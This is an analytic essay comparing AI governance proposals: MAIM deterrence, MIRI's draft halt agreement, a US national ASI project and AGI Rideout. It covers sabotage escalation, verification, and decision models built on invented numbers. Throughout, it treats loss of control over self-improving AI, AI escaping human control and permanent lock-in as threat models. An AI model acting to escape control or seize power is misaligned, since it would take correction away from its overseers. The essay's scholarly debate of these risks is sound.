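Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to race, both expected and wanted a single power to dominate. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher call a plan of this kind the US National Project. The American government would build ASI before anyone else, use it to "quash" competing projects and perhaps force other countries to join a US-led order. Under this plan, a rival's project is the offence because it could end the American lead.

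Hendrycks and colleagues also think ASI could make one country dominant, but they want several powers to keep one another in check. They treat a bid for dominance by any of these powers, including the United States, as the offence. Barnett and Scher also think ASI could make one country dominant, and they would have everybody stop developing it, whoever is ahead.

Fearon does not expect AGI to bring dominance over nuclear powers, so he thinks the danger justifies neither an intensive arms race nor pre-emptive attacks. He thinks governments should focus more on terrorists who might use AGI to make weapons of mass destruction. Someone who agrees with him has a reason to treat a first strike as the offence, because it would risk war to prevent an advantage that would not be decisive.

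In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a policy that fits this view. They would make the American AI industry more resilient, hoping to deter conflict without slowing the country's technological progress.

The table sorts these plans by how they would treat rival projects and strikes on those projects. A strike here means a cyberattack or physical attack on an AI project, not a nuclear first strike on military forces as in Bostrom's "safe first strike" type.

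| | Strikes on AI projects allowed | Strikes on AI projects banned or discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival projects banned** | Scher and colleagues' draft agreement; the US National Project | *A Narrow Path* |
| **Rival projects allowed** | MAIM, until a project becomes a bid for dominance | AGI Rideout |

The draft agreement and the US National Project fall in the same category because both would allow force against a rival's project. Their supporters still want opposite things, since countries that joined the agreement would give up their own ASI projects too. *A Narrow Path* is the hardest to place because ControlAI objects to one state imposing a ban, which is close to opposing strikes but not the same. AGI Rideout tries to make strikes pointless, and does not make them illegal either.

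### How MAIM is meant to work

Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, where neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

A country that races towards ASI may be able to dominate the others if it keeps control of what it builds, but if it loses control, the AI may threaten everyone. Its rivals have a reason to stop the project in either case, so they don't need to work out which is more likely. Even its allies might want the project stopped, since a loss of control would endanger them too.

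The clearest trigger for sabotage is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research and development for the next generation of AI. Human researchers using AI as an assistant would not trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja agree with their critics that "AGI" is too vague a threshold to base a threat on.

The response would then escalate in steps:

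1. Spies find out where the project is and how far it has got.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage it, for instance by tampering with a training run so that the model turns out worse.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre or its power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centre.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

If the threat works, a country that foresees this sequence never begins the race. For that to happen, rivals must be able to observe and damage each other's projects, and know which acts will provoke which response. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to tell one another how they would escalate, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want inspections, in which an AI could examine a rival's code and report only whether it complied with the rules, which would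 protect the rival's other secrets.

Bunkers or perfect security would undermine MAIM. Hendrycks is more concerned with keeping out terrorists than with keeping out superpowers. Delaney draws the awkward conclusion that a government that wanted MAIM to work should not give its AI companies the highest level of cybersecurity.

MAIM would enforce its ban on dominance through sabotage. If all attacks on AI projects were prohibited, states would have no way to enforce that ban until they agreed on another method. Superintelligence Strategy, the paper that proposes MAIM, does object to attacks that are premature or larger than necessary, so it calls for settling the steps of escalation beforehand.

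MIRI's draft agreement also relies on force as a last resort, but it forbids every ASI project. MAIM leaves room for advanced projects that proceed slowly and where rivals can see them. Members of the agreement would settle its limits in advance, whereas under the simplest form of MAIM each state decides for itself when a rival has gone too far.

This difference would shrink if the violator were the United States or China. No other member could easily overpower either, so enforcement would depend on nuclear powers threatening to sabotage one another's projects, as in MAIM.

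### Why MAIM's authors reject a monopoly project

Hendrycks and colleagues compare four strategies: leaving developers alone, a moratorium, a monopoly and the multipolar arrangement they prefer. The monopoly would be an American project to build superintelligence first, modelled on the Manhattan Project. A superintelligence that obeyed its owners might give them what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "strategic monopoly on power", or complete control over the world's future. They concede that this would probably require overcoming nuclear deterrence, which would be difficult.

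Their main objection is that rivals would wreck the project before it succeeded. Large data centres are easy to find and hit. Many researchers at American companies come from rival countries or have family there, and many others would not get a security clearance. Protecting the project against the intelligence services of a superpower would take so much time and money that the United States would become less competitive, and protecting the buildings from physical attack would take still more.

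These are practical objections, and they would weaken if the United States found a way to hide or protect its data centres. The fear of losing control would remain, and so would Forethought's objection to a single project, because a project that nobody could sabotage would be even more useful to a director planning a coup. Two people who both oppose a monopoly today could therefore disagree about it later, if one of them opposes it only because they doubt it can be defended.

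### When a state would strike

A government that is thinking of attacking a rival's project has to compare what the attack would prevent with what it might start. It prefers to strike if

**fall in the rival's chance of success × loss if the rival succeeds > cost of the attack + chance of escalation × loss from escalation**

To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose a government thinks its rival has a 30 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage. It rates the harm from that outcome at 80 and the harm from a major war at 100.

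| | Cyberattack | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's chance of success after the attack | 10% | 5% |
| Expected loss avoided | 0.20 × 80 = 16 | 0.25 × 80 = 20 |
| Cost of the attack itself | 2 | 5 |
| Expected loss from escalation | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0.25 × 100 = 25 |
| Total cost | 7 | 30 |

The cyberattack is worth making, but the missile strike is not. Suppose the rival then begins an intelligence recursion, and the government raises its estimate of the rival's chance of success to 60 per cent. If missiles would still cut that chance to 5 per cent, they would avoid an expected loss of 0.55 × 80 = 44, which is more than the loss of 30 from the strike itself. With these figures, a missile strike is worthwhile once the estimate passes 42.5 per cent.

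The calculation rests on the government's beliefs, which may be wrong, as Karl Mueller stresses in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. A government that wrongly expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has the same reason to attack as one that is right. Mueller groups the ways of averting such an attack under protection, threats and reassurance, each of which changes a different part of the calculation. Protecting the data centres reduces what an attack would achieve. Threatening to retaliate raises the expected harm from escalation. Reassurance reduces the loss that the potential attacker expects if it does nothing.

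Building protection can also prompt an early attack. If a finished bunker meant that a cyberattack could only reduce the rival's chance from 30 to 25 per cent, the attack would avoid a loss of 4 but cause a loss of 7, so the government would hold back. Before the bunker is finished, an attack would still avoid a loss of 16, so the government may attack then, when it might otherwise have waited to learn more.

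Reassurance is difficult for a reason Fearon described in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He asked why states fight when war harms both sides and a peaceful deal should leave both better off. One of his answers was the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to treat its rival fairly, but nothing will force it to keep the promise once it is strong enough to break it. The rival knows this and may attack while it still has a chance of winning.

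In the example, suppose that the country building ASI promises to leave its rival alone, and that the rival would lose only 10 if the promise held. A rival that fully believed the promise would have no reason to launch the cyberattack, which would avoid a loss of just 0.20 × 10 = 2. But it would still prefer to attack unless it was at least about 64 per cent sure that the promise would hold.

Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it once it had a decisive advantage, because other countries could no longer put pressure on it. He mentions the idea of building the promise into the AI, with instructions that forbid it to help overthrow foreign governments and require it to block any attempt to build a replacement without the same rule. That would bind the United States only if its developers could make an ASI follow such a rule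 reliably, and China would believe it only if its own experts could check. Delaney also doubts that the United States would agree to such a strict constraint.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

Delaney reduces the case for MAIM to three premises and gives each a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the country threatening sabotage, though the roles could be reversed.

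| Premise | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI | about 70% |
| China then sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months | about 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying these together gives about 25 per cent as his estimate of the chance that sabotage and threats will restrain the United States. He says that whether they should depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much the extra time would help with alignment and how much one minds sharing the future with China.

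His reasons for doubt show that MAIM works only if AI advances at a certain pace. If progress is too sudden, China will not notice in time. If it is slow, China can follow close behind, perhaps using stolen models, and the United States never gains an advantage worth going to war over. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* also disputes the analogy with nuclear deterrence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Delaney doubted that either country could get far enough ahead, since their AI capabilities were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country whose AI took over the research could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one.

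Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, raise a more basic objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They point out that the threat might not deter a determined rival, even one that believed it. The rival loses its programme if it stops, and also if it carries on and its enemies sabotage it, so it may as well try.

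Suppose, again with invented numbers, that success is worth 50 to the leading country and that sabotage would prevent it nine times out of ten. If sabotage destroys only the project, racing is worth 0.1 × 50 = 5 on average, and stopping is worth nothing. The country would stop only if each successful attack also did other damage worth more than about 5.6. Missiles that destroyed data centres used by ordinary businesses might do that much damage, but a secretly corrupted training run probably would not. The mildest forms of sabotage, which are the least likely to start a war, are therefore also the weakest deterrents.

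Hendrycks and Khoja think that, in practice, no state facing MAIM would pursue dominance at all costs, but they reply that MAIM would be useful even against one that did. That state would have to spend money on defences instead of research, and it might avoid the riskiest methods if those were most likely to provoke sabotage. If it refused every demand for openness, its rivals would at least know what it intended. But slowing a race and making it less reckless would achieve much less than preventing it.

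Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND authors, later argued in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is not credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. He prefers mutual restraint and greater resilience. Hendrycks and Khoja think conventional sabotage would work. They argue that the data centres are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that a few attacks on the supply chain for AI chips could interrupt it for months or years. This disagreement is about facts, and better defences could settle it in Mazarr's favour.

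They also disagree about who the aggressor is. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja apply the same words to the attempt to dominate everyone through ASI. They say rivals could consider that attempt an act of war, and they describe sabotage as self-defence. Disabling an ASI project looks like self-defence if the project would end other countries' independence. But if Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect those countries, it looks much more like an unprovoked attack on another country's industry.

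### Red lines and what rivals can see

A threat works better if the other side knows what will set it off. Delaney worries that the leader could add computing power and lengthen its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth fighting over. David Abecassis of MIRI objects that an intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to act after it began. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the recursion at months or years. If it proved too fast, states could agree to act at an earlier point.

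They add that deterrence can work without precise limits. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the first acts of sabotage to show that somebody has crossed a line the parties had not made clear in words.

That last point fits badly with another of their replies. When critics objected that a victim might not be able to tell who was behind an attack, Hendrycks and Khoja answered that MAIM does not depend on the victim knowing. The risk of anonymous sabotage can deter a country, but if sabotage is supposed to be a warning, the victim has to recognise it as one. A government that finds a cut cable outside a data centre may blame criminals, an accident or the wrong country, and it won't know whose demands it has to meet to make the attacks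 stop.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries would find it harder to track one another's progress than the MAIM proposal admits, so a state might strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps suggests that the uncertain period before AGI is the main source of danger, because states will be guessing about one another. She thinks a faster and more open race could be safer because it would shorten that period. Miles Brundage disagrees in the same collection because he thinks speed makes developers neglect safety. It is also unclear why countries in a hurry would become more open.

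Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to ASI dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that countries could attack each other's data centres without having heard of the proposal. But MAIM also includes advice to keep data centres easy to inspect and damage, which makes a mistaken attack easier too. Frelinger and Mueller would make them harder to damage. MAIM's supporters rely on attacks remaining effective, while supporters of resilience want attacks to achieve so little that nobody launches one.

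### Where each arrangement might break down

Barnett and Scher compare four ways that governments could respond to advanced AI. In their preferred one, Off Switch and Halt, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere and eventually use them. Light-Touch resembles the situation when they wrote in May 2025, with private companies developing AI and the government mostly leaving them alone. Threat of Sabotage is similar to MAIM. Barnett and Scher rate each scenario for four dangers, including "lock-in", meaning a lasting bad outcome such as a stable global dictatorship.

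| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of two authors who work for an institute that campaigns for a halt, so the table is more useful for showing where they expect each arrangement to fail.

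The US National Project can fail at many points. The government has to stay ahead, avoid sabotage and war, prevent theft of its models, retain control of self-improving AI, and turn its technical lead into power over other countries. Even if it succeeds, whoever runs the project may use it to seize power. Barnett and Scher suggest that aiming for one specific strategic capability could be safer than building a superintelligence and deciding afterwards what to do with it.

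Barnett and Scher expect Light-Touch to end because governments will not leave private companies in charge of something so important to national security. Before then, foreign states may steal the models, and companies may release powerful ones openly. Defences would have to keep up with every new weapon AI made possible, which Barnett and Scher think is very unlikely in biology.

The Halt is hard to set up, delays the benefits of AI and does not settle what should happen after it. Barnett and Scher admit that a government could abuse the power to switch AI off. They believe careful design and control by several countries would reduce this danger, but they still rate the danger no lower than under Light-Touch.

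Threat of Sabotage depends on timing. It is stable only if

**time to detect a breakout + time to stop it < time the breakout takes**

A breakout is a secret advance beyond the level of AI that rivals will tolerate. If it took six months, and a rival needed four months to discover it and three to prepare an attack (again, invented numbers), the sabotage would come a month too late. Better algorithms could shorten the breakout, and better security could lengthen the time a rival needs to discover it and prepare an attack. Repeated sabotage may also stop working as each side learns to block the methods its rival has already used. Sabotage also depends on security that keeps out terrorists but not rival states, which may be impossible to maintain for long.

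States could gain time by agreeing to inspections or dismantling some of their data centres. Barnett and Scher note that the more states did this, the more the arrangement would resemble an Off Switch. Hendrycks and Khoja also hope that deterrence will lead to verified agreements, because a country that can already disrupt its rival's project can demand inspections. The two pairs therefore agree on many of the measures but differ over their purpose. Under MAIM, two countries could keep developing AI once each had convinced the other that it wouldn't seek dominance. Barnett and Scher fear that both might then rush to build ASI for the profits and lose control of it, and that neither would have a reason to sabotage the other.

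## What threat models leave unexplained

The dangers an author fears do not alone determine what that author wants to ban. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues and the strategy by Hendrycks and colleagues both warn of rivalry between states, terrorists using AI to make weapons, and AI that escapes human control, but only the draft agreement asks for a halt.

### Two plans with the same dangers

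Hendrycks and colleagues are as blunt about losing control of AI as many supporters of a halt. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, all designing their successors without human help. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would take a year. They think anyone who started such a process at full speed would very probably lose control of it, and they call this the default outcome. Like MIRI, they think there may be only one chance to get it right.

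Most of the remedies in *Superintelligence Strategy* are predictable from the dangers they address. The paper proposes limits on access to counter terrorism, and domestic chip factories to deal with a shift in economic power. But it proposes deterrence, in the form of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), against both runaway AI research and a rival's superweapons. A reader who knew only how dangerous the paper considers runaway research would probably have expected it to propose a halt.

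Scher and colleagues rank dangers by whether humanity could recover. Most of the dangers they list come from people using AI as a tool, including mass unemployment, war, biological attacks and police states. These could be worse than anything in history, but Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive them. An AI that stopped being a tool could permanently take power from people. They consider a halt the only acceptable protection against that, and say it would reduce the other dangers too.

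The ranking explains why MIRI puts misalignment first, but it doesn't explain the disagreement, because Hendrycks and colleagues share most of the ranking. The worst way they think an American project to build superintelligence could end is "omnicide", the death of everyone. They want governments to accept no more risk than the three-in-a-million limit the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, when some scientists feared that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The 10 per cent chance of extinction that MIRI calls unacceptable is about 33,000 times as high.

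The two plans differ more over where the danger begins. Hendrycks and his co-authors draw the line at AI research that runs without people. Short of that, they think careful developers can keep individual systems under reasonable, though imperfect, control by correcting their behaviour in training and adjusting their internal workings. Scher and colleagues at MIRI would stop much earlier, to leave room for error. Their wide margin gives up useful AI for little gain if everyone can recognise the point where the danger starts, but if nobody can, stopping only at full automation may be too late.

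The proposals also differ on what kind of problem alignment is. MIRI sees it as a hard technical problem that researchers may solve if they have enough time. Nobody knows how much they need, so the draft allows for decades. Scher and his co-authors say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues call the control of automated research a "wicked" problem, one that has no clear definition and changes with every attempt to solve it. They compare it to keeping a large institution true to its mission. On this view, people could not finish the work in advance, however long they waited, and would have to keep improving the safeguards as the AI improved.

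Still, Hendrycks and his co-authors do not want anyone to start the automated research now. They expect deterrence to postpone superintelligence, but they don't want the stand-off to last for decades. Under their plan, several countries would eventually supervise a slow version of the research, accept very little risk and share the benefits. MIRI's conditions for lifting its halt also include a cautious project that the whole world can monitor. Both plans could therefore lead to similar projects, and they differ mainly in how they would make everyone wait.

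### Whether a halt can be verified

Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons a moratorium would fail. Militaries want the same abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a pause. Without a way to verify compliance, each country would also suspect the others of working in secret and would keep working itself.

This criticism dates from early 2025, months before MIRI published its draft, and was aimed at a *voluntary* moratorium. Part of it is the claim that countries will break treaties unless somebody threatens force. MIRI's draft allows force as a last resort, so that part does not apply to it, but the objections about checking and about military demand still do.

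MIRI's plan for verification starts with hardware, because only a few companies can make the chips that leading developers need. Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and police look for existing chips through sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Inspectors would then have continuing physical access to the chips, so they could tell whether the owners were training new models or running old ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this monitoring.

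Scher and his co-authors reject two easier systems. If a system relied on owners to volunteer their chips, China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding some. Remote checks alone would not work because an owner could decline to install the software. To enforce the ban on research, inspectors would also examine the smaller training runs that the draft permits. An unfamiliar method in one of them would suggest that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

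Many methods for verifying an international AI agreement remain undeveloped. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report by MIRI's Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, lists many barriers to the methods it surveys. Scher and Thiergart argue that several incomplete methods could work well together, but that governments must start developing them early because some will take a long time no matter how much governments spend.

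Other passages in Hendrycks and colleagues' paper weaken their objection. When they discuss smuggling, they say that satellites can easily reveal undeclared data centres. They think spies could follow the work of most AI companies through a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program. They also expect countries to adopt verification during the stand-off, citing Scher and Thiergart's report. If rivals can see one another's projects well enough to deter them, they can probably verify at least part of a halt.

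A narrower version of the objection is more convincing. Under MAIM, a country only has to notice projects big and advanced enough to threaten it, and it can act on suspicion. Inspectors under the draft agreement have to catch training runs far smaller than today's largest, and they need evidence that will persuade other governments. But MAIM's most important line is between AI that helps human researchers and AI that replaces them, and a data centre looks the same in satellite photographs either way.

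Military demand is harder to address, because a general may still want advanced AI after inspectors show him that the other side has stopped. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger, and propose starting with less demanding steps that build confidence and openness. Whether a general sees an advanced AI as a weapon or as a hazard to his own side depends on whether he expects it to obey him. The feasibility of a halt therefore depends partly on what governments come to believe about alignment, regardless of what the people proposing the halt believe.

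*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests the closest precedent may be START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. It set detailed technical limits and had sophisticated ways of checking them. The treaty was meant to last 15 years, and a country could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. The Soviet Union collapsed long before the 15 years ended. Russia later suspended its participation in a successor treaty, accusing the United States of breaking the rules.

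START shows that bitter rivals can accept intrusive inspections, which supports MIRI's proposal. But the fate of its successor shows that inspections cannot keep a treaty in force once relations break down. START also left both countries with thousands of warheads, so neither had to give up nuclear weapons entirely. A halt would require them to forgo something they have never had but might expect to be decisive.

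Scher and his co-authors admit that their measures could fail because of a country outside the agreement or a member's secret project. Leaders might then have to decide whether to trust the agreement or abandon it and build ASI themselves. Anyone who thinks this is likely to happen has a reason to oppose the halt, even if they share all of MIRI's fears about ASI.

### Alignment difficulty and time

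In 2024 three researchers compared three strategies to try to work out which beliefs favour each. Under cooperative development, several developers follow national and international rules and build defensive technology before dangerous technology spreads. Under strategic advantage, the United States, perhaps with its allies, takes control of its AI companies and tries to develop advanced AI first. Under a global moratorium, countries jointly slow or stop work on the most capable systems.

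They sorted these strategies by how difficult alignment turns out to be, on a scale from 1 to 10, and by how long it will take to develop AI that can replace a human remote worker at any task that matters to the economy or to science. The table simplifies their heat map of the results.

| Difficulty of alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3): current methods are enough | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
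| Moderate (4–7): methods that are still experimental are enough | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Cooperative development or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Very hard (8–10): researchers need a new approach, or nothing works | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

If alignment is very hard, winning a race is pointless because the winner loses control too. If it is easy but time is short, misuse becomes the greater worry, and one strong project might contain it before defences are ready. Over several decades, rules and defences have time to catch up, and people may find a safer way to build AI. The researchers thought a moratorium might be best even with easy alignment if the technology were only two or three years away, because society would have no time to adapt.

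Takeoff speed is roughly how long AI takes to go from having little effect on the economy to automating all of it. A slow takeoff helps cooperation because laws and defences can keep up, while a fast one helps a country that wants to pull ahead. A fast takeoff also strengthens the case for a moratorium but leaves governments less time to organise it.

In their view, the offence–defence balance largely follows from the two main variables. When alignment is hard, defenders struggle to build AI they can rely on, and when time is short, society cannot adopt new defences fast enough. But the link is loose, because an obedient AI that arrived in 30 years could still make it easier to design a virus than to stop one.

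The heat map rests on the large assumptions that all three strategies are possible and that nobody has a reason beyond the map's two variables to prefer one. The researchers made these assumptions to isolate the effect of the variables, but did not believe them. They thought governments would be easiest to persuade of cooperative development and hardest to persuade of a moratorium. They also assumed that China might negotiate in good faith and that regulators could write safety tests that work.

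MIRI fits the map well, since it expects alignment to be very hard and fears that time is short. Hendrycks and colleagues do not fit it well, because their view of full-speed automated research puts them near the same corner, yet they reject a moratorium and choose a strategy that is not on the map. They do so mainly because they think a moratorium would not work, and the map does not include whether a strategy is feasible.

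One reader objected that the map leaves out unequal stakes. Each square shows the best strategy for someone who *knows* how hard alignment is, and nobody does. The reader argued that even a modest chance that alignment is hard makes a moratorium the better choice, because a misaligned AI would do much more damage than a delay, unless the moratorium was likely to prevent good AI forever.

Suppose, for illustration, that a moratorium does 5 units of harm, while carrying on does none if alignment is easy and 100 if it is hard. A moratorium that always worked would be the better choice whenever the chance of hard alignment was above 5 per cent. Someone who thought there was a 90 per cent chance that alignment was easy would be in the top row of the map, but should still want to stop.

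One of the researchers accepted that uncertainty makes a moratorium look better than it does on the map, but replied that a partly effective one could be the worst result, because careful developers would lose their lead and the time to build defences. If the moratorium in the example worked only one time in four, the chance that alignment is hard would have to be above 20 per cent to justify it. If a failed attempt did extra harm, that chance would have to be higher.

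Other readers argued about how much leakage a ban can tolerate. One thought governments could control AI chips much as they control pseudoephedrine, a cold remedy that criminals turn into methamphetamine. Another answered that some pseudoephedrine always gets through, and that a country can tolerate a leak that leads to a batch of drugs but not one that leads to a pandemic. The first reader replied that such leaks matter only if a few chips are enough to build a dangerous system.

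### A model with three threats and three bans

A small model with invented numbers can show which beliefs are cruxes. It has three threats, and severity runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is extinction.

| Threat | Chance | Severity | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Misuse | 20% | 20 | 4 |
| Permanent tyranny | 15% | 40 | 6 |

A government can choose one of three bans. Each ban prevents some share of each loss if it holds, and burdens people even if it fails.

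| Ban | Loss of control prevented | Misuse prevented | Tyranny prevented | Chance that the ban holds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capable AI (a halt) | 80% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 2 |
| Open access | 10% | 70% | 0% | 60% | 0.5 |
| Monopoly | 20% | 0% | 70% | 50% | 0.5 |

The value of a ban is then

**chance that it holds × expected loss it prevents − cost**

A halt that held would prevent a loss of 8 + 2 + 3 = 13, more than twice as much as either of the other bans would. But it has only a 20 per cent chance of holding, so its value is 0.2 × 13 − 2 = 0.6. The access ban is worth about 1.8 and the monopoly ban 2.6, so the government bans monopoly.

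| Change from the original numbers | Halt | Access ban | Monopoly ban | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.6 | Monopoly ban |
| Loss of control is twice as likely (20%) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | Monopoly ban |
| The halt is twice as likely to hold (40%) | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 | Halt |

Doubling the chance of losing control would not change this government's decision, so its estimate of that chance is not a crux. A halt would become the best choice only if the chance of losing control rose above about 43 per cent. The decision does change when the chance that the halt will hold crosses about 35 per cent.

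This resembles the disagreement between the two plans. Hendrycks and colleagues could become much more worried about losing control and still reject a halt because they expect it to fail. A campaigner would be more likely to persuade them by demonstrating an inspection method than by describing the danger again.

A belief can also become a crux when another belief changes. Once the government thinks a halt has a 40 per cent chance of holding, the chance of losing control affects its choice again. If the chance of losing control fell from 10 to 5 per cent, the halt would be worth 1.6 and the monopoly ban 2.1, so the government would go back to banning monopoly. Asking an author for a single crux can therefore be misleading unless the author also states their other beliefs.

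The model leaves out the researcher's worry that a failed halt could make matters worse. It also treats the chance that a ban holds as fixed, although a government more afraid of losing control would probably try harder to make a halt work.

### Differences in values

Most of the numbers in the model are factual estimates, such as the chance of losing control or how well inspectors would do. Nobody knows the true values, but evidence could change a reasonable person's estimates. The numbers in the severity column also depend on what that person cares about.

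Suppose two people agree on every fact in the model and both think a halt has a 40 per cent chance of holding. They can still want different bans if they disagree about how bad permanent tyranny would be. One gives it a severity of 40, which makes the halt worth 3.2 and the monopoly ban 2.6. The other thinks it as bad as extinction and gives it 100, which makes the monopoly ban worth about 5.8 and the halt 5. The monopoly ban becomes the better choice above a severity of about 67. No experiment will settle their disagreement.

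In MIRI's ranking of dangers, Scher and colleagues put police states among those that humanity would probably survive. Later in the same paper, they warn that one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence and make their rule permanent. People would survive such a regime, but if it were permanent they would never recover their freedom. It therefore ranks below extinction if dangers are ranked by whether people survive, but much closer to extinction if they are ranked by whether people can recover.

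Part of the dispute over how tyranny compares with extinction is factual. Someone may rate tyranny as low in severity because every past dictatorship has ended, and could change their mind if they saw that AI surveillance made revolt impossible. Someone else may prefer tyranny to extinction purely because of their values. They expect the tyranny to last forever, but they still prefer it because people would go on living and might find some happiness.

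Estimates of the loss from a halt also mix facts and values. Hendrycks and his co-authors want the Western world to stay at the forefront of AI. Scher and colleagues list losing America's lead among the drawbacks of their plan and accept it. In the model, if the halt has a 40 per cent chance of holding, raising the loss from 2 to 3 makes the monopoly ban the better choice. A patriotic American and a citizen of a country with no AI industry might choose different numbers even if they agreed about AI.

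Hendrycks and colleagues compare possible policies by how much control they involve. They class both a pause and nationalising AI companies as high control, and recommend the medium option on every question. They may do so because they dislike government power or because they judge that extreme policies fail. Outsiders can't easily tell which, but only the judgement about extreme policies would change if a pause turned out to be enforceable.

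### Dangers chosen for an audience

This explanation assumes that authors name the dangers that actually motivate them. An author who wants to persuade a government may instead stress whatever that government already fears.

In 2023, Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on AI that called for reducing "the risk of extinction". In a later paper, Hendrycks and colleagues say the best way to approach AI is through national security, and they write mostly about rival states, terrorists and chips. The change of emphasis suits a different readership, but it does not show that anyone was insincere. The later paper also discusses extinction, and the two positions are consistent.

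MIRI also adapts its argument. The book behind the draft agreement predicts extinction outright, but Scher and colleagues argue from a 10 per cent chance, which many more experts accept. They add that people who don't fear misalignment may support a halt for other reasons. They do this openly, but a reader who mistook the 10 per cent for their own estimate would misunderstand why they want a halt lasting decades.

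Better evidence would come from comparing what the same author told different audiences at about the same time. The title page of Hendrycks and his co-authors' paper labels it the "Expert Version", so one could start by comparing it with their writing for the general public. If an author ranked terrorism first for generals and unemployment first for trade unions, but proposed the same ban to both, the author probably chose the ban before the reasons. Private drafts or letters could show this more directly.

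A ban that outlived its stated justification would also suggest another motive. Suppose a company wanted to outlaw open weights because of bioterrorism, and researchers then found a reliable way to remove the dangerous knowledge from a model. If the company kept demanding the law, bioterrorism was probably not its main reason, and protection from competitors would be an obvious possibility. But the company might have had several honest reasons from the start. The test is much fairer if authors say beforehand what would change their minds, because readers can then check whether it does.

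## Whether the lists can be combined

Some of the bans described so far undermine others, which makes them hard to combine for a government that fears runaway AI, terrorists and dictators. Restricting access leaves dangerous models with a few approved holders, which makes a coup easier. Sharing the models more widely gives thieves more places to steal them from. A halt would prevent such models from being built, but it needs an enforcer strong enough to stop every country, and people may come to fear that enforcer too.

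### Where one ban undermines another

Forethought wants several bodies that can check one another, but each body that receives a copy of a model's weights adds to the risk of theft that an access ban is meant to reduce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any organisation holding a copy has a 2 per cent chance each year of having it stolen. The yearly chance of at least one theft is then 2 per cent if only the developer has a copy, about 18 per cent with ten holders (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and about 64 per cent with 50.

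The developer could instead keep the only copy and let auditors, legislators and opposition parties use the model over the internet. That protects the weights, but the developer could cut off its overseers or give them a weaker version than its own staff use. Storing a second copy with an independent body would make this much harder, and would raise the yearly chance of theft only to about 4 per cent. Sharing therefore conflicts with secrecy only to a limited extent, since two or three holders may be enough to check one another, although 50 would be reckless.

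A halt avoids this problem while it lasts, since nobody would have a system much more capable than existing ones. But it gives the enforcer great power. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China can amend the rules between themselves, while other members can only recommend changes. Countries that refuse to join cannot own chips or chip factories that could lead to ASI if nobody supervised them. A member that leaves must first give up its large clusters or make them permanently unusable. Inspectors may require devices that let the Executive Council switch off chips remotely if it can't confirm how their owners are using them.

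Neither government could use the Council alone, so it is not quite a singleton. But that does little to protect a third country if Washington and Beijing agree. Brazilians or Indians who fear foreign domination might see the halt as two foreign powers dominating them together.

The halt also postpones the question of who should hold a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues sketch six stages, and in the fifth the world works on alignment, misuse and concentrated power. They describe the sixth, in which somebody builds ASI safely, in one sentence. Whoever builds it will face the same choice between sharing and guarding a system, but the system will be far more powerful.

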